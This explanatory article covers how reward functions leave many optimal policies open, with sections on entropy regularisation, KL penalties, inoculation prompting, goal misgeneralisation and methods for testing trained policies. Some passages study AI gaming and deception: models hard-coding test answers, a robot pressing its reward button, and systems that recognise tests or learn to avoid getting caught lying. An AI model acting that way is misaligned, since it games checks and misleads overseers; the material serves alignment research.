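| 0.1 | 33.3% | 66.7% | Under 0.01% | Over 0.999 |

As the temperature falls to zero, the robot stops leaving and takes each of the three routes equally often, so it goes right two times in three. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that, in any finite problem, the limit is the optimal policy with the highest total entropy bonus, if some optimal policy has a finite penalty in their version of the objective.

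The preference for the right is not evidence that the right is better for the designer. If a builder split the right passage in two with a partition, there would be three equal routes instead of two, and the chance of going right would rise from a half to two thirds. If a vase stood at the entrance to the right passage, the robot would then break it more often.

With discounting, the bonus at the split counts for less because it arrives one step late. The odds of going right become $2^\gamma$ to 1, which is a 65% probability when $\gamma$ is 0.9. The odds can also be much more uneven. For example, one of two equally rewarding actions might lead to a place with two tied actions on every later step forever, while the other leads to a place with no choices. At the same discount factor, the first action's extra bonus adds up to $9\tau\log2$, so the odds of taking it are $2^9$, or 512, to 1 at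 every temperature.

Jhaveri and colleagues propose another way to lower the temperature. They compute the action values at a lower temperature $\sigma$ and choose actions at $\tau$, with the ratio $\sigma/\tau$ also falling to zero, as it does when $\sigma = \tau^2$. The bonus for later choices then shrinks too fast to affect earlier ones, so the robot ends up choosing evenly among the optimal actions in each state. At the fork, it goes left half the time and takes each right-hand corridor a quarter of the time. In their three-state test, the ordinary method settled on one of two optimal actions in the first state, while the new method kept choosing both equally.

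They also look at ties between safe and risky behaviour. In one test problem, one action gives a return of 2 for certain and another gives 4 or 0 with equal probability. The expected returns are the same, so the objective ranks the actions equally, but a designer who cares about risk would prefer one of them. The two ways of lowering the temperature produced different distributions of returns in this problem.

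Regularisation can fail to recover an optimal policy when actions are continuous. Suppose an action is any number between 0 and 1, and only exactly 0.5 earns a reward. A policy that must stay close to uniform choice has zero probability of picking 0.5, so lowering the temperature never recovers the optimal policy. Even in less extreme problems, it is unclear whether the soft-optimal policy converges as the temperature falls, which was one reason for the new method.

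### Penalties for moving away from a reference model

Developers of language models often train with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the trained model's outputs $y$, where $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_0$ is the reference. It is zero when the two policies agree. If every state offers the same number of actions and the reference chooses evenly among them, the penalty equals a constant minus the trained policy's entropy.

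For a single prompt, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative of reward minus penalty to zero:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If two outputs have the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so training leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for whole groups of outputs with equal reward. The formula also gives no probability to an output that the reference model would never produce, whatever its reward.

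Suppose a model solves a programming problem properly in 30% of attempts, passes the visible tests by hard-coding the expected answers in 10%, and fails in 60%. The reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise.

| Output | Before training | Penalty strength 0.5 | Penalty close to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| General solution | 30% | 62% | 75% |
| Hard-coded answers | 10% | 21% | 25% |
| Failure | 60% | 17% | 0% |

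Hard-coding becomes more than twice as common, although it never earns more reward than a general solution. Starting from a reference model with the proportions reversed, training would produce a model that hard-codes three times in four and earns the same reward.

### Policy gradient without a penalty

Even without an explicit penalty, training may stay close to the starting policy. Policy gradient methods change the policy's parameters directly to make better-than-average actions more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that these methods favour the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, because they train on the model's own outputs. Their proof covers a single choice with a pass-or-fail reward and assumes, among other conditions, that the set of available policies is convex.

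The proof treats training as two alternating steps. The first keeps only the successful outputs, in their existing proportions. The second fits the policy to that distribution as closely as possible. In the programming example, this leads to 75% general solutions and 25% hard-coded ones.

Plain gradient ascent can produce a different policy. Suppose the program stores a score for each of the three kinds of output and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, the exponential formula in the soft-optimal policy. An exact gradient step raises the score of each successful output in proportion to its current probability, so the general solution, which starts out more common than hard-coding, pulls further ahead. By the time failures fall to about 1.3% of outputs, general solutions make up 94.2% and hard-coded answers only 4.5%. If hard-coding had started out three times as common as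 the general solution, it would have won by the same margin.

A variant called natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by the change in probabilities rather than in scores. It raises both successful scores equally, which preserves the ratio of three to one. The reward, the starting policy and the parameters are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes only from the learning algorithm. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) describes a third tendency, in methods that train a policy together with an estimate of its value.

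Shenfeld and colleagues tested their idea by measuring what models forgot. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained some models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for success and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers. They then compared the models on the new task and on unrelated skills.

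At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept their old skills almost intact, while the fine-tuned models lost much more, especially after training on mathematics. The reward did not measure the old skills, so the models could differ in them and still do about equally well on the new task.

In a smaller experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues built the tie into the task. A network received an image of a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so for an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. They then measured how much each network had forgotten about a second task, recognising clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence from the original network explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models, the corresponding figure was 71%.

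Supervised fine-tuning on a calculated set of correct answers, chosen to be as close as possible to the original network's, made the network forget even less than reinforcement learning did. So how much a network forgets depends more on which policy training reaches than on which method is used, and reinforcement learning didn't reach exactly the closest policy.

### What a controller learns from its early mistakes

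Exploration can also determine how a controller behaves in states from which training never started. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, analyse this for systems simple enough to study exactly. The state $x_h$ is a list of $D$ numbers and the controller is a table of numbers $K$:

$$x_{h+1}=Ax_h+Bu_h,\qquad u_h=Kx_h,\qquad \text{cost}=\sum_{h=0}^{H}\lVert x_h\rVert^2$$

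The matrix $A$ describes how the system moves on its own, $B$ describes the effect of the control $u_h$, and $H$ is the number of steps. The objective doesn't penalize control, and the control can push the state in any direction, so an optimal policy brings the state to zero in one step. This requires the controller $K$ to satisfy $(A+BK)x_0=0$ for every starting state $x_0$ used in training. If those starting states don't span all $D$ directions, infinitely many controllers meet this condition, because it doesn't constrain what they do in the remaining directions.

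Suppose the state is a pair of numbers that swap places on every step unless the controller intervenes, and every training episode starts at (1, 0). An optimal controller must send (1, 0) to (0, 0) in one step. It then never reaches (0, 1) during training, so its response there doesn't affect the training reward.

However, training begins with a controller that does nothing. In the first episode the state swaps back and forth, so it also visits (0, 1), and the first update improves the controller's response at both points. With the step size that Razin and colleagues choose, this single update produces an optimal controller. It leaves a fraction $2/(H+2)$ of the motion from (0, 1) uncancelled, which is a half for episodes of two steps and a tenth for episodes of 18.

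If the state had stayed still instead of swapping, training would never have reached (0, 1), and the controller would still do nothing there. The same would happen in the swapping system if training began with a controller that already handled (1, 0) perfectly. The controller learns to handle unfamiliar states only because its errors early in training lead it into them.

Razin and colleagues prove that this holds generally. A controller that starts at zero gives no response in any direction perpendicular to every state it met during training. For a system that cycles through $D$ directions, they also compare the trained controller with a baseline that is optimal in training but does nothing elsewhere. On their two measures of error from unseen starting states, the trained controller's error is at most

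$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

times the baseline's. With five directions, this is 64% for episodes of five steps and under 3% for episodes of 45.

The baseline is also the optimal controller with the smallest weights. In ordinary linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data, but here it doesn't always find the baseline. Rules about implicit bias in supervised learning therefore don't automatically apply to control.

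For randomly generated systems, the theory is much weaker. Razin and colleagues guarantee that the first update brings some improvement only if the update is very small. With five directions and five steps, the largest improvement their bound guarantees is about 15 parts in a trillion. The case for typical systems therefore depends on their experiments. Across 20 runs with different seeds, controllers for random systems handled unseen starting states substantially better than the baseline, though usually less well than controllers for the cycling system. Controllers for a system that stays still showed no improvement.

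They also trained neural networks to hold a simulated pendulum upright and to fly a simulated quadcopter to a target. An untrained network exerts little control, so early in training both systems fell and passed through states below their starting positions. The final controllers worked almost perfectly from lower starting positions that training had not used.

To show that this wasn't inevitable, Razin and colleagues trained other networks with an extra objective that favoured steering towards the wrong target from unseen starting positions. These networks also did well from the training positions but badly elsewhere. A cost function that covers only the training positions therefore gives both kinds of controller about the same score.

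However, lucky exploration is a poor substitute for a complete reward. A quadcopter can learn about low altitudes by falling because low altitudes happen to affect its reward, but a robot can wander past a vase during training without learning to avoid it, because its reward never depends on the vase.

### The wording of training prompts

The prompts used to train a language model can determine what it learns from a given set of answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B on programming problems whose sample answers hard-coded the result of the one visible test. They used the same answers with two versions of the prompt. One only posed the problem, and the other also asked for code that would pass the provided test and fail on other inputs. At test time, neither model's prompts included that request.

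The model trained with the request wrote more correct programs and hard-coded fewer answers, measured with two hidden tests. With two of the four requests, it did better than the original model, although every sample answer in its training data was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

When the training prompts don't ask for hard-coding, a model can only reproduce the sample answers by hard-coding without being asked. An inoculation prompt adds a request to hard-code, so two policies fit the data equally well: always hard-coding, and hard-coding only when asked. The method works when training produces the second policy.

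Wichers and colleagues found similar effects in three other settings, two of which contain clear ties of their own:

- In a mathematics dataset, the user's proposed answer was always right, so agreeing with the user and agreeing with correct answers came to the same thing. Telling the model in training that the user was correct usually reduced its agreement with wrong answers later.
- In a set of restaurant reviews, every review that mentioned ambience had a high rating and every other review had a low one. An instruction to rate ambience highly made the model rely on it less when the prompt no longer contained the instruction.
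- In a set of persuasive but abusive replies to online posts, four of five requests for mean or harassing replies reduced abuse at test time, compared with adding a safety instruction only at test time.

The proposed explanation is that a prompt which already draws out the behaviour leaves less for training to change. If so, prompts that draw it out more strongly before training should work better. The correlations between the two were 0.57 for hard-coding in a second model, 0.57 for agreement, 0.69 for abuse and 0.90 for reviews. The explanation is incomplete, because the requests worked on the original Qwen model even though none of them made it hard-code. Small changes in wording also mattered. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

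These experiments show that training on the same target answers can produce different behaviour under a new prompt. They used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show that the models had equal reward. The models may not even have fit the training data equally well, because requesting hard-coded answers makes those answers easier to predict from the start.

The bad behaviour may also persist under other prompts. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions too. In 2025, Tan and colleagues used inoculation to reduce this effect, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, and saw less of the wider misbehaviour in standard tests. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained this way still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including a benign one.

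### Several motivations behind the same behaviour

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris extended this reasoning from behaviour to motives with their behavioral selection model. Training selects systems by their behaviour, so different motivations can survive it if they all lead to high reward.

Turner's essay has an earlier version of this argument. Training that selects for reward selects equally strongly for whatever accompanies reward during training, as in the maze where every door was red. Turner uses this to argue against the assumption that training will produce an agent that cares about reward itself. A robot that gets a reward each time it puts away rubbish could come to value tidiness, reward or something else that always accompanied them.

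We can tell such motivations apart only in situations where they lead to different actions. The table gives the predictions for a rubbish-collecting robot whose overseer delivers reward by pressing a button.

| What the robot pursues | In training | The robot can reach the button | It learns that no more reward will come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting rubbish away | Collects rubbish | Leaves the button and carries on | Carries on |
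| Reward | Collects rubbish | Presses the button | Stops |
| Another goal, for which it has to seem useful | Collects rubbish | Presses it only if that helps the other goal | Stops once seeming useful no longer helps |

Turner uses the same contrast to define a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The third kind of robot is the hardest to identify, because it may recognise a test and act as it did in training. It could therefore also help to know how a system came to behave well, such as which motives influenced it before reinforcement learning and which it acquired first.

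Turner thinks reward is unlikely to become the main motive. Reward strengthens the reasoning that led to it, and a robot collecting rubbish is probably processing information about rubbish, not about the button. A robot that already values tidiness would also have a reason to avoid pressing the button, because pressing it could change its values. He argues that selecting for reward need not produce a reward-seeker, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it above all else.

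*Reward Function Design*, a collection of notes on alignment, is more pessimistic about rewards that depend only on visible behaviour. A penalty for lying looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught lying, so the notes predict that the AI will end up motivated to avoid getting caught.

Whether a policy that never lies ties with one that lies only when nobody will notice depends on the overseers. Suppose a lie earns an extra 1 if nobody notices and loses 10 if somebody does. If overseers would catch every lie in training, the two policies behave identically and earn the same reward. But if one episode in 100 offers a chance to lie unnoticed, the second policy earns 0.01 more per episode on average, so further training strengthens the worse motive.

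Stopping training early might prevent a system from fitting such errors too closely. But according to the same notes, this creates another problem, because the system's motives then depend more on the order of its experiences.

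## Testing a trained policy for behaviour the reward left open

When several policies earn the same return, details such as the random seed decide which one training produces, and the return can't tell the designer whether it is an acceptable one. A useful test has to measure something the reward leaves out, or put the policy in conditions that training didn't cover. A designer can do this in four steps:

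1. List what matters besides the reward, and turn each item into a number that a program can record. For a cart balancing a pole, the list might include the cart's greatest distance from the centre, its average velocity and how often it changes direction.
2. Train several policies that differ only in their random seed, check that their returns are about equal, and compare them on every item in the list.
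3. Run these policies for longer than the training episodes lasted, and from starting states that training didn't use.
4. Search for the policy that does worst on the list while still earning close to the maximum return.

Measuring the cart's position reveals whether it is parked off-centre, and a longer run reveals whether it is drifting slowly.

### Comparing policies from different seeds

Comparing seeds has a precedent in supervised learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process under-specified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. To detect this, they retrained a model many times with a small arbitrary change, usually the seed. After checking that the copies did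 equally well on held-out data, they stress-tested them with inputs chosen to reveal differences.

In one case they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model called BiT, which shared their early training and differed only in the last stage. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

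| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The ResNet-50 copies differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on damaged ones. The larger model was more accurate on every test, but its copies differed more on images with altered contrast than the ResNet-50 copies did.

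The drop in average accuracy and the spread between copies are separate findings. D'Amour and colleagues point out that identically trained models should all show the same defect if the training data conflict with what the user wants, but that the models differ if the data leave something open. Rewards work similarly. Every well-trained robot breaks the vase when the route past it is shorter, but only some do when the routes are equally long.

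However, agreement between seeds doesn't show that the reward determined the behaviour, because training can produce the same one of several tied policies every time. Even if the policy varies between seeds, a few runs can miss the unwanted one. If each run has a probability $p$ of producing it, $n$ runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. With two equal corridors and $p=0.5$, five runs miss it about 3% of the time. If $p$ is 0.1, the designer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

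The tester also has to decide how large a difference counts. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on equally good models that behave differently, uses two kinds of threshold. Two models exhibit "multiplicity" if they differ by no more than a set amount on every performance measure but by more than a set amount on some other measure. For a trained policy, the performance measure is the return and the other measures are the items on the designer's list.

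Reward models, which predict human judgements of a language model's answers, can also differ in this way. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy on held-out data could give very different rewards once developers used them to train a language model or select its answers. Both uses favour answers unlike those in the held-out data, and the reward models disagree about such answers. Improving a language model's score on one reward model did not reliably improve its score on another trained on the same data. All the reward models shared some errors, so comparing seeds would not have revealed them.

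### Longer episodes

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment that shows what a longer test can reveal. An agent moves around a grid, earning 1 for each apple and losing 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear, so shields are useful only while monsters remain.

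Shah and colleagues trained three agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps respectively, then ran each for 100 episodes of 200 steps and averaged the results. The agents trained on 100 and 200 steps behaved almost identically. The one trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples.

Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields earns nearly as much reward as one that prefers them only while monsters remain. Training on short episodes therefore does little to favour one policy over the other. After the first 25 steps, the agents had often destroyed all the monsters. The agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields it no longer needed, although it did collect some apples.

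This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of pursuing the intended goal in those conditions. The term does not cover an agent that gets stuck or moves at random.

The agent in this experiment created the new conditions itself by destroying the monsters. A tester who varied only the starting positions and kept episodes at 25 steps might never have seen the fault.

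### Moving the goal

The best-known tests move the reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with varied layouts but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

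If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, a policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end take the same path and earn the same reward, so more training on such levels can't separate them. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, trained its standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

Suppose instead that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels have the coin somewhere else. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two policies earn the same on all the other levels, then

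$$J(\pi_{\text{coin}})-J(\pi_{\text{right}})\le\alpha$$

because ignoring the coin can't lose more than 1 on any level. A small $\alpha$ breaks the tie but leaves the wrong policy near-optimal. When Langosco and colleagues varied this fraction, moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a more general version. If the levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy goal make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of training, then some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum return pursues the proxy goal wherever the two conflict. If nearly every level in use distinguishes the goals, such a policy could be within 1% of the maximum in training and earn almost nothing in use. The theorem proves only that the policy exists, not that training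 will find it.

They therefore also trained agents on three grid-world tasks, with the distinguishing levels making up 0.001% to 10% of the total. In one task, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10%, but about 1% was enough when the proxy goal was a dish that usually held the cheese. The 2% that worked in CoinRun can't be relied on for other tasks.

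The behaviour in CoinRun was consistent across seeds, so comparing seeds would not have exposed the fault. The tester has to change the level and may need several changes to identify the goal. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, but theirs carried on through it in all 114 cases, which suggests that it had learned to keep moving right.

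The training method also used a critic, a second component that estimated the return from each situation. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. A tester who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

One maze experiment trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things. The training reward is consistent with both goals, so the designer has to decide which one was intended before judging the test.

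In another task, the agent used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it was almost always worth picking up another key. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

A program can find distinguishing levels by searching for high regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the policy gets there. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used such searches to choose training levels. In most of their experiments, the search picked distinguishing levels more often than random sampling did, and when those levels made up 1% of the cheese-in-the-corner task, the resulting agents went for the cheese.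 The same search could test a policy that has already been trained.

Choosing levels by how far the agent falls short of the best possible return requires knowing that return. In the keys-and-chests task, one version of this method used the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level as its estimate. This made levels where the agent had never done well look harmless, and training on the chosen levels worked less well than ordinary training.

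The search also measures regret with the reward function, so it finds only levels where the policy loses reward. It would miss a robot that breaks a vase on one of two equally short routes, because the robot's regret is zero.

### The worst policy that still scores well

To find out how much harm a reward permits, the designer can keep the environment fixed and search over policies. Let $D(\pi)$ be the designer's score for a policy, covering the items on the list, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest shortfall in return that the tester still counts as good. The search is then

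$$\min_{\pi}\;D(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge J^*-\varepsilon$$

This becomes a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves exactly, under three conditions. The states and actions must be finite, the tester must know the transitions, and the designer's score must be a discounted sum of fixed numbers $g(s,a)$, one for each state and action. The return and the designer's score are then both linear in the occupancy measure $d$, and the program is

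$$\min_{d\ge0}\;\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,g(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a)\ge J^*-\varepsilon$$

$$\text{and}\quad\sum_{a}d(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)\quad\text{for every }s'$$

Here $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$, and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. The last line ensures that some policy produces these visits. Dividing each $d(s,a)$ by the total for its state gives that policy's action probabilities.

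Running the program again with a maximum instead of the minimum shows the best a high-scoring policy can do. The table gives the results of both searches for the earlier example of two corridors with a vase on the right, where the designer now cares only about the chance that the robot breaks the vase. Each entry gives the lowest and highest chance among the policies that pass.

| Steps on the left, right | Optimal policies only | Within 1% of the maximum | Within 5% |
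|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 4, 3 | 100% | 90 to 100% | 50 to 100% |
| 3, 4 | 0% | 0 to 10% | 0 to 50% |

As before, optimal policies never break the vase when the right route is longer, but this protection weakens as the margin grows.

The margin should reflect how far trained policies usually fall short of the optimal return. If it is too small, the search misses policies that training could produce, while almost any reward fails the test if it is too large. Any margin above zero allows rare bad behaviour, so if the designer could never accept a particular harm, no positive margin is small enough unless the environment makes that harm impossible.

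Some concerns fit the linear form only if the state records more about the past. If the state records whether the vase is still whole, the score can capture whether the robot ever broke it by counting the step on which it breaks. Scoring the greatest distance a cart reaches needs a similar addition to the state. The variance of the outcome isn't linear in the occupancy measure, so a designer who cares about it needs a different method.

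For large or unfamiliar environments, the tester can train a policy to do the search. Its reward on each step is $\mu r-g$, where $\mu$ is now an adjustable weight. The program raises $\mu$ when the return falls below the required level and lowers $\mu$ when the return exceeds it.

Fixing the weight in advance generally doesn't work. With a fixed weight, the robot in the last row of the table either always goes left or always breaks the vase, except at one exact value where all mixtures of the two tie. A fixed weight would therefore miss the policy that breaks the vase 10% of the time.

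If this kind of search finds a harmful policy with a high return, the reward permits the harm. If it finds none, it may have missed one. A linear program gives a definite answer either way, provided the model of the environment is right.

### Looking for variety

The worst-case search covers only the items on the designer's list. Another approach is to train a set of policies that all score well but behave as differently as possible, and then watch them. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, do this by solving

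$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\;\tfrac12\sum_{i}\min_{j\ne i}\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_i)\ge\alpha J^*\text{ for every }i$$

where $\psi_i$ is the average of a list of features under policy $\pi_i$, and $\alpha$ is now the fraction of the maximum return that each policy must earn. For a simulated body, the features are the positions and velocities of its joints. Each policy tries to get as far as possible from its nearest neighbour in the set.

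One policy is trained on the task reward alone. Each of the others also gets a bonus at every step for features that its nearest neighbour shows less of. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) counts these other policies as near-optimal when their average reward is above $\alpha$ times the first policy's. The program gives the bonus more weight when a policy is above this threshold and shifts weight back to the task reward if the policy falls below it.

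Zahavy and colleagues tried this on a simulated two-legged walker with a simple reward for standing. With ten policies and $\alpha=0.9$, the behaviours included standing on both legs, standing on either leg with the other lifted forwards or backwards, standing with the legs apart, and stamping. All of the policies scored highly. Lowering $\alpha$ produced more variety because it left more policies to choose from.

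DOMiNO had several predecessors. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method from 2015, divides behaviour into a grid and keeps a high-scoring solution for each cell. Novelty search with local competition, from 2011, keeps a collection of solutions without using a grid. DIAYN, from 2019, uses no task reward and trains skills that an observer can tell apart by the states they visit. SMERL, from 2020, adds a diversity bonus only when a policy's return is high enough, but Zahavy and colleagues found that it needed more tuning than DOMiNO.

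Researchers developed DOMiNO to make agents more robust, not to check rewards. In one set of experiments, they changed the walker's body or surroundings, for example by repeatedly disabling two joints. They tried each of the ten policies ten times, picked the best and ran it 40 more times. When the changes were large, the chosen policy often earned 1.5 to 2 times as much as a single policy trained only on the task reward. This shows that policies with similar scores in the original task can earn very different rewards when conditions change.

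Such a set is useful as a test mainly because it can remind the designer of something missing from the list. Someone who watches the walker stamp may realise that stamping would damage the floor, add a measure of impact, and then use the worst-case search to find how hard a high-scoring walker can stamp. For cartpole, a MAP-Elites grid with the cart's final position on one axis and its velocity on the other would show much of the behaviour that the survival reward leaves open.

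The choice of features limits what these methods can find. Comparing joint positions, for example, does not steer the search towards policies that differ in their effect on a vase. The variety objective is also hard to optimise exactly, so a set of ten policies can miss much of the behaviour the reward allows. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, some of the policies found may have up to 10% less return than the optimum, so the tester should check whether the differences remain with a smaller margin.

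### When a policy has passed

A passed test covers only what the designer measured, in the conditions the tester tried. Even in those conditions, it can miss rare failures. If 300 random episodes contain no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Retraining with a new seed can also produce a different policy, so the test result may not apply to the retrained one. A system that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it.

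Checking every possible course of events in one environment removes only the uncertainty about rare failures in that environment. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, December 2025) reports what can happen to policies that pass such a check. The Rashomon effect is the existence of equally good models that work differently inside.

Their environment was a small simulated city in which a taxi must pick up and deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They calculated an optimal policy for completing five jobs and trained 100 neural networks to copy it, each with a different seed. A verification program then calculated every state each network could reach and the exact probability of reaching it. On this comparison, 82 of the networks behaved identically and completed the five jobs with probability 1.

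Gross and colleagues also ranked the inputs, such as fuel and position, by how strongly small changes in them affected each network's output. Many of the 82 networks had different rankings. The researchers took five of these networks and increased the number of jobs. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
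| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The longer tasks were possible, since an optimal policy completed all ten jobs. The networks probably failed because the extra jobs led to combinations of inputs that weren't in the training data, including a higher count of completed jobs. Their behaviour on five jobs could not have shown which network would cope best with seven.

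The networks' internal differences might have given some warning, but the experiment doesn't show this. All five networks had different rankings, so there was no comparison with networks whose rankings matched, and those might have diverged just as much.

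## Changing the reward or the training to rule out unwanted policies

When a test reveals a bad policy with a high return, most designers add something to the reward and train again. This can work, but the new reward may also have loopholes. The alternatives are to rank the things the designer cares about or set limits on them, to treat the reward as uncertain, or to train under a wider range of conditions.

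### Adding terms to the reward

The DeepMind Control Suite's version of cartpole has a fuller reward than CartPole-v1, which only counts steps survived. According to its source code, the reward on each step is a product of four factors:

$$r=\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}\times\frac{1+0.1^{(x/2)^2}}{2}\times\left(1-\frac{u^2}{5}\right)\times\frac{1+0.1^{(\dot\theta/5)^2}}{2}$$

As before, $x$ is the cart's position and $\theta$ is the pole's angle from upright. Here the push $u$ can be any value from −1 to 1, including 0, which means no push.

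| Factor | Range | Sample value | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole angle | 0 to 1 | 0.992 at a lean of 10° | Letting the pole fall |
| Cart position | 0.5 to 1 | 0.78 at 1 unit from the centre | Parking off-centre, drifting, wide rocking |
| Push | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 at full force | Wasted effort |
| Pole's angular velocity | 0.5 to 1 | 0.956 at 1 radian per second | Fast wobbling |

The product is 1 only when every factor is 1, which requires a motionless, upright pole, a cart at the centre and no push. Parking the cart 1 unit away no longer earns as much as holding it at the centre. Small departures still lose little reward, and resting 0.1 units from the centre lowers it by only 0.3%. No factor depends on the cart's speed, so a cart that drifts from the centre to 0.2 units away over 10 seconds loses only about 0.4% of its return.

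Multiplying the factors also makes the reward 0 when the pole hangs straight down, because the angle factor is 0, wherever the cart is and however hard the agent pushes it. If the factors were added instead, an agent could collect reward for keeping the cart centred even with the pole down.

Designers can easily misjudge how strong such a term is. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.cartpole* adapts the reward for another robot simulator. According to a comment in it, the position factor is 0 when the cart reaches the edge of the screen, but the code below the comment can't return less than 0.5.

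The Control Suite also has a sparse version of the task, which gives a reward of 1 when the cart is within 0.25 units of the centre and the pole is within about 6° of upright, and 0 otherwise. In this version, policies tie again because the reward is the same wherever the cart rests inside that region.

### The constant in the reward

A designer could instead keep CartPole-v1's reward of 1 per step and subtract a small penalty for distance from the centre:

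$$r=1-0.1\times\frac{|x|}{2.4}$$

Over 500 steps, a cart that stays exactly at the centre earns 500. A cart that drifts at 0.2 units per second is $0.004t$ units from the centre at step $t$. Its distances add up to about 500 units, so it loses $0.1\times500/2.4\approx21$ and earns about 479, which breaks the tie between the two policies. Falling early still lowers the total reward, because even a cart at the very edge earns 0.9 for each extra step.

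Suppose the designer drops the constant 1 to simplify the formula, leaving only the penalty. A cart that balances carefully, at an average of 0.05 units from the centre, gets a return of about −1.04. A cart that always pushes the same way drops the pole after about ten steps, before it has gone far, and gets about −0.03. To get a higher return than that over 500 steps, a balancing cart would have to average within about 1.3 millimetres of the centre.

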